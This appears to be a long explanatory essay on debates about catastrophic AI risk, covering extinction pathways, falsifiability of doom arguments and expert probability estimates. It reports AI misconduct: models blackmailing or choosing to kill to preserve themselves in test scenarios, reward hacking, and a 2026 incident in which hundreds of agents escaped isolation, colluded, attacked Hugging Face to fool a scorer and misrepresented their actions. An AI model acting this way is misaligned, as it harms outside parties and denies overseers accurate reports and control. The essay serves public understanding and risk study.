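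*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part as a flowchart running from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford basic necessities. The last step is doubtful, because a rich society could tax the machines and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. But people who can still vote might set up these payments and protect them in law before they lose their influence.

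Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as strikes, new political movements or a change in what the public thinks AI is for. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that countries which held back would lose out to those which didn't. That explains why resistance would harm a country, but people have often accepted heavy losses to keep power over their own lives. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by the prospect of resistance, because he thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could provoke severe social conflict before any such system exists.

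Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* risk is one of an abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible. A country weakened in these ways might collapse after a blackout that it would otherwise have survived.

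Her argument is a good reason not to judge each harm in isolation. A critic who shows that neither unemployment nor a cyberattack could destroy civilisation alone hasn't shown that they couldn't do so together. But the collapse would also have to be irreversible, which is the hardest part to establish. Her diagram includes partial recoveries along the way, so she would need to explain why recovery stops after the final shock.

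Unlike hers, Kulveit's scenario requires no collapse. The economy could look healthy throughout, so watching for a crisis would not be enough. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. Steady increases in AI's role and in legal complexity would support the warning, but they wouldn't show when people could no longer turn back.

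### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *Gradual Disempowerment* all mention extinction, but none of them tries to calculate whether a particular weapon could cause it. Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to do so in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

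He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Extinction is a demanding standard. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

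Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team concluded, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach all of them, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

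The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and that an AI could spread it around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND as saying it could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

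The third route was climate change. Ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because survivors could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its own hypothesis, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

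For any of the routes, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, though he accepts that somebody could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The fourth is a severe constraint at present, because data centres would lose power soon after the people who run the grid died.

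Press accounts that reduce the study to "AI can't kill us all" therefore overstate its result. The team found extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. It also concluded that governments should track who makes large quantities of the most potent greenhouse gases. Vermeer recommends restricting these gases, reducing nuclear arsenals and improving surveillance for pandemics. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain disaster.

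### One disaster or a campaign

Bremmer expects crises from AI, but "not Skynet launching the nukes". RAND agrees with him that a nuclear war started by AI would probably not cause extinction. But its study does not support his stronger claim that the dangers stop short of ending civilisation. RAND set aside societal collapse to examine extinction, and a war that used every warhead could easily destroy civilisation while leaving hundreds of thousands of people alive.

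Bremmer is also thinking of separate events, with time to recover after each. An enemy that wanted everyone dead could follow one attack with another. According to The Sociable, RAND considered this and noted that a pathogen might not have to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. If a disease left 800,000 people alive and a second attack killed 99% of them, 8,000 would remain. The second attack would probably kill a smaller share, because the survivors would be the people who were hardest to reach or had learned to hide. But unlike an earthquake or an ordinary epidemic, an enemy that could stay in operation would have time to look for them.

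The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, extends this argument in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, about 0.01% of the population. The group argues that an AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, then bring about extinction by any method, over any length of time. On this view, RAND should have assessed how hard it would be for an AI to take control rather than how hard it would be to kill everyone at once.

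The reply is right that winning would be much easier than immediate extermination. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities. An AI would need comparable force, or enough influence over people who had it, and the example doesn't show how it would get either. The Germans also didn't go on to kill all the Dutch. An AI that ruled the world would still need a reason to kill everyone, so RAND's first requirement remains. One reader complained that the reply should have given a concrete example of a method RAND had missed.

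Kulveit and colleagues challenge that first requirement. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for pandemics and climate sabotage. But people who were outbid for food and energy could die out without any AI intending it, much as animals die out when farmers clear a forest. RAND didn't examine that route. It is slower than the others, which gives people more time to stop it, but it doesn't require an AI that secretly intends harm.

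The evidence for the five pathways is very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, does not rank them, but it describes different evidence for each. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, and includes several companies' decisions to add safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. The report finds that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, and that experts disagree about how likely one is. The attack on Hugging Face came after the report was published in February 2026, and is a reason to take escapes from containment more seriously than the report could.

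| Pathway | Steps already observed | Steps still assumed | Largest plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for biological weapons | Models give expert biological advice; scientists have tried to get round safeguards on dangerous research | A novice completes the laboratory work; the pathogen spreads widely and kills a large share of those it infects | Hundreds of millions of deaths; extinction only if someone also hunts down isolated survivors |
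| Attacks on infrastructure | Hackers use AI; AI agents have broken into an outside company | Attackers disable many regions at once and prevent repairs for weeks | Mass death, but not extinction |
| Loss of control of AI that does AI research | Models help to build their successors; agents have escaped containment | Research speeds up enough to produce superintelligence, which is hostile, conceals it and can survive without people | Extinction |
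| Seizure of power by a small group | Governments use AI for surveillance; a few firms hold most of the computing power | Machines replace soldiers and officials, obey one group and overcome every rival state | Permanent worldwide tyranny, an existential catastrophe even if most people live |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Companies give AI some human work and decisions | AI replaces nearly all labour; voters and governments fail to respond in time; nobody can reverse the change | Permanent loss of control over humanity's future, possibly followed by extinction |

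## Can claims about losing control of AI be tested?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper used this idea in the 1930s to distinguish science from other kinds of belief. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, but "AI will one day escape human control" is not, because however long people wait, it could still happen later.

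The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is almost as hard to check. It is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. Nothing that happens before someone builds one can contradict this claim, and the only direct test is to build one and see whether anyone survives.

Scientists often can't check a prediction about the distant future directly, so they test what else the theory implies. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. The same theory of how stars burn their fuel also implies what young and old stars should look like now. If the stars in old clusters had the wrong colours, astronomers would lose confidence in the forecast for the Sun. A theory about why a superintelligence would turn on people is partly a theory about what training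 does to AI models, so that part could be tested on the models companies train now.

A single observation usually changes the odds between two theories and rarely refutes either outright. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one theory to its probability under the other. Suppose you think theory A is a quarter as likely as theory B, and then you observe something that was 60% likely under A and only 20% likely under B. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability of A rises from 20% to about 43%. If the observation had been 90% likely under both theories, the odds wouldn't change. Much of the dispute about loss of control is over whether both sides should have expected today's models to behave as well as they mostly do.

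### What should today's models be doing?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the fear of AI catastrophe is unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) gave a much fuller version in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that their critics think what they are doing will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check their arguments without trusting them.

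Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training leaves an AI with preferences that are "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly at odds with ours. Yet millions of people use AI models every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict such plots.

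Yudkowsky and Soares had already given their answer in the book's online appendix. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly train them to imitate people and sound friendly. A model's friendly words therefore reveal little about what is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies fit both generosity and a plot to poison everybody, but nobody takes the plot seriously without some specific sign of poison.

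A model's friendly talk is a weaker reason for trust than a colleague's home-baked cookies. People trust the baking because they have long experience of colleagues and because nobody has altered this colleague's brain to produce the behavior. A company does adjust a model until it sounds friendly, so the model would sound that way whatever its goals were.

The essay's complaints also conflict. If the theory predicts that people would catch models plotting, it is falsifiable and has done badly so far. If it doesn't, the absence of plots is no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares decide what the theory predicts after seeing the evidence. They point out that neither man foresaw language models or expected models this capable to be so easy to make friendly, yet both now say their theory was compatible with these things all along.

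In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. argues that existing models haven't attacked humanity because they would gain nothing by it, since none could survive without people or take over the world. S.K. adds that the best models can probably detect when someone is testing them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that pointing to a lack of data doesn't answer a logical argument about the future.

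Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore poor evidence for either side. But if defenders expect a weak model with bad goals to behave well, they can't treat every chatbot that misbehaves in public as confirmation.

### Eighty-one papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature, which might be harder to criticise than a popular book. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of academic journals, and found 233 contributions on AI and existential risk, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers, noting how it defined AI and risk, how it handled dates and probabilities, and what it said about the social and material conditions that AI depends on.

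Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support. Many papers assumed that machines would become conscious or self-aware without showing how. Others calculated when AI would escape control, or how likely this was. Hardly any discussed the chips, money, politics or companies that would have to be in place first. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these imagined futures can't be proven or disproven, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are.

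A weak literature is a reason to give its conclusions less weight, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. The review also misses much of the debate. It acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject, and its search predates both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The complaint about consciousness doesn't apply to that book's main argument, since an AI could pursue the wrong goal without being conscious.

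One of the exceptions they praise shows that parts of the theory can be tested. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway self-improvement by pointing to slower growth in hardware and declining research productivity. Both can be measured, and new measurements could count against his argument.

### Alien goals or human faults?

Yudkowsky and Soares do make a claim about present models. Their appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour that they say look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts":

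- Claude Opus 4 schemed and resorted to blackmail;
- several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented;
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks;
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler";
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update;
- chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

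Barnett and colleagues answer that nothing on the list is alien, because Hitler was human and people have always blackmailed, cheated and flattered. They think the list better supports a theory of "human drives", and they add that the behaviour listed is rare.

S.K. offers stranger examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok became MechaHitler after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and S.K. doubts that more than a few ordinary people would react that way. But nobody has shown that an alien goal caused either case. A model trained on most of the internet could have picked up a fixation on spirals from text written by people.

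An AI with human faults would still be dangerous. S.K. says that if AIs had the same drives as people, making them safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that one human who became superintelligent would be a serious danger, because he would have preferences that other people don't share. But human faults would be somewhat more predictable, because testers know to look for lying and cheating and might not think to look for a goal that no person has ever had.

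The argument over evolution is also about whether developers can predict a model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured creatures that left descendants and produced people who love ice cream, a result they say no outside observer would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues call this a bad analogy because evolution could alter only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model, adjusts every connection in the network in small steps that reduce its errors. They think this is closer to how a child learns, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it.

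They are right that the two processes differ, but being able to adjust every connection doesn't give developers control over what the model ends up pursuing. A forum commenter points out that developers adjust all those connections using a fairly simple score and update rule, and often find a suitable score by trial and error. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

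Another commenter cites the bicycle to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for foresight, because researchers knew about such failures before he began writing about friendly AI. The prediction that training can produce unintended goals has come true, but people who don't expect extinction also made it. Once the researchers saw the bicycle going in circles, they could change the reward.

### Learning from successive versions

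Engineers made cars, aircraft and electricity safer by building one version after another and fixing what went wrong. Barnett and colleagues say AI companies have done the same. In their account, OpenAI made its language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems that appeared, without anyone finding a general solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working when it is needed most. They divide history into a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill us or resist changes to its goals, and a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

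Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs likewise to pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people can use that time to find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing AIs to enslaved young dragons. It would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that no one knows how raising dragons slowly would turn out.

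Slow growth would give people more chances to learn, but there would still be a first system that could defeat humanity, and engineers would have practised only on systems that couldn't. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares this to landing on Mars. Tests can only approximate the conditions a craft will meet in the Martian atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its builders hadn't anticipated. The crash cost more than a hundred million dollars, but engineers could still send another lander. Yudkowsky and Soares say we couldn't try again after losing to a superintelligence.

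The main question is whether fixes made to weak systems would still work in strong ones. A fix may well survive a small increase in capability, just as a brake that works at 50 kilometres an hour will probably work at 55. But if developers penalise a model every time they catch it lying, it might stop lying or it might lie only where they don't look, and they would record the same improvement in either case. Gradual progress helps much less if the later model is better at recognising tests.

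Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, also found this crux, by using language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The extracted reasoning included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opponents disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

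LeCun expects a countermeasure to every new danger, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy says permanent safety would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. That standard seems too high, since most bugs don't kill anyone. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but if the dispute is about causes more than values, evidence might settle it.

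### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model acting through software tools must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. They bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

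OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part, so the other 500 hadn't all refused. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

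METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. One of the first accounts, published by Fortune (2026) in July, had reported that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

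The agents also tried to falsify the records. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agent misrepresented something it had done, always on a small scale.

METR had to infer the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Even so, about 1,300 transcripts are a much better basis for judging the motive than anyone outside OpenAI had in July.

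The attack fits Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and its agents pursued a passing score in a way that harmed another company. But Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, among the most plausible future risks. Both views made cheating likely, so the cheating alone should hardly change their relative odds.

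The scale of the attack is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the typical publicly known case six months earlier was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. On an optimistic view, models that companies had been patching for years should not have gone from that to an attack by hundreds of agents.

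OpenAI also had time to learn from the behaviour, which emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. A technology becomes safer over successive versions only if somebody responds to the faults in earlier ones.

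On the other hand, people survived the failure, studied it and published what they found, much as Barnett and colleagues expect in the middle period they describe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the attack is weaker evidence about the products most people use, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards after the event.

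METR's account of the agents' motive gives little support to the prediction of extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a model hiding its hostility until it could win would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack. But the agents did try to deceive the system judging them, and Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to fear that behavior in a more capable system.

Some of what happened was not in either side's argument. Cotra had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, or to press one another to make such sacrifices "in a very human way". Yudkowsky and Soares come closest with the dragons' nod, but their dragons are fully grown and want to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues discuss how training shapes a model, but not what hundreds of agents might do together. The agents' loyalty to one another does look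 human, as Barnett and colleagues' theory would suggest, but it made the attack worse.

Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure that distance. Her other forecast is easier to check. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Researchers could test that in a sealed simulation.

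### Observations that would separate the two views

METR wants independent investigators to find the root causes of incidents like the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Their answers would be far more informative about the risk of losing control than another year of chatbots behaving well.

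The following would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training produces goals which developers can't reliably predict or correct, and would count against Barnett and colleagues:

- A company trains a fault out of one model, and it returns in a more capable successor in a form that the company's tests miss.
- Models behave well when they can tell that they are being tested and noticeably worse when they can't.
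- Agents keep pursuing something, such as access to computers, across unrelated tasks where it earns them no reward and no human example explains it.

These would support Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make AI safe by correcting successive versions, and would count against Yudkowsky and Soares:

- Investigators trace the Hugging Face attack to particular rewards, and agents trained without those rewards don't repeat it under the same conditions.
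- Repairs hold through several generations of more capable models, even when outsiders who did not design the repairs try to break them.
- Researchers use a model's training data to predict, before anyone runs it, what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations, and they are usually right.

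## Do the stated probabilities of catastrophe mean anything?

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days should see rain on about ten of them. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure of more than 10% that way, because the next decade will happen only once. He is reporting how strongly he believes that AI will kill everyone within that decade, and other prominent researchers disagree widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

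Some estimates can't be compared. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is higher, but his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's if he expects governments to intervene.

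### Different people, different questions

In a survey, everyone is at least asked the same question. The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that, according to its *FAQ*, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question is about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the newest survey. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies, analysed 1,580 of them, and published the results in September 2026.

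The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, paid more attention to the reasons behind the numbers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute had 169 people forecast various disasters over four months in 2022, and rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on these dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also runs a standing panel, whose answers from May and June 2026 are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

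The tournament figures in the table below come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), for which Kauk asked chatbots the AI Impacts question.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
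| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter above 1% |
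| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |

Three of the medians in the table are 10%, but they don't describe the same danger. A researcher who fears a permanent tyranny can answer 10% to the AI Impacts question while thinking extinction very unlikely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, since a loss of $100 billion is enough even if nobody dies. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

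The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but their mean rose by only about two percentage points. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of about 1,500 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a couple of dozen of them had answered lower. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

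Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the others may have had different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part after reading an earlier set of questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics refused for that reason, the results overstate how worried researchers are. But according to Portfolio, the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. If Coxon is right about what his former colleagues believe, including too few of them would make the results understate how worried researchers are.

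The format of a question can matter even more than the choice of respondents. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds of one in some number, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People with a settled estimate would not change it that much because of the format.

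A survey also can't show how much people worry about a danger unless it lets them name their own worries. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since you can think there is a 10% chance of disaster some day and still worry more about fake news this year.

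### No past cases, no theory, no score

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a theory, or a record of successful predictions, and that nobody who forecasts AI extinction has any of these.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one. People have tried several reference classes for AI extinction: extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting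 deaths from AI so far, as analysts count deaths from terrorism. The count would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would cover only present technology, and the warnings are about future systems.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate how often much larger asteroids should hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has comparable laws for the progress of AI or the behaviour of governments, but people still build models. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated an average risk of 1.6% for a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, but warned that such an average misleads when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

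The remaining check is the forecaster's own record. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If you give rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, you score 0.7², or 0.49. If you give a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen, you score 0.0001. A forecast of one in a million would have scored almost exactly zero. So a forecaster who says 1% when the true risk is one in a million exaggerates it ten-thousandfold but scores only about 0.0001 worse, a difference that luck on a few weather forecasts would hide.

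Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They assume the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. You would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates very small risks.

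This is true of an ordinary forecasting record, which has very few questions about rare events, but someone could design a better test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If his figures were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so he would have good reason to think them too high. A few hundred questions could show that a forecaster habitually exaggerates such risks, though it would take vastly more to distinguish a one-in-ten-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The absence of past cases is the harder problem, because someone who predicts rare storms or bankruptcies well might still be bad at predicting what superintelligence would do.

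Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Combining forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

### 241 models and one answer

Kauk's study shows that agreement between estimates can be weak evidence that they are right. Kauk asked models from 33 developers for a probability of catastrophe, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated each request five times. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers and almost never chose malicious use.

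The models' close agreement is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including polls of experts, and developers adjust their answers by similar methods. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Half of the models came out before March 5, 2026, so those models can't have copied the 10% median that AI Impacts published that September. They could still have learned from the earlier surveys and from years of argument about them.

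Models that share sources are likely to share errors, which makes their average less reliable. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, because measuring the errors would require knowing the true probability.

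Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's answer rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This is harder to explain as models repeating what they read in training. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some understanding of what they can do, but says the results don't show it. More capable models may instead have learned more from writing by worried people. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

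### Why people still want a number

People who decline to give a probability still have to judge the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in their essay. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. That limit shows they have a sense of which numbers are too high, though they don't offer it as an estimate. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader sensibly asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

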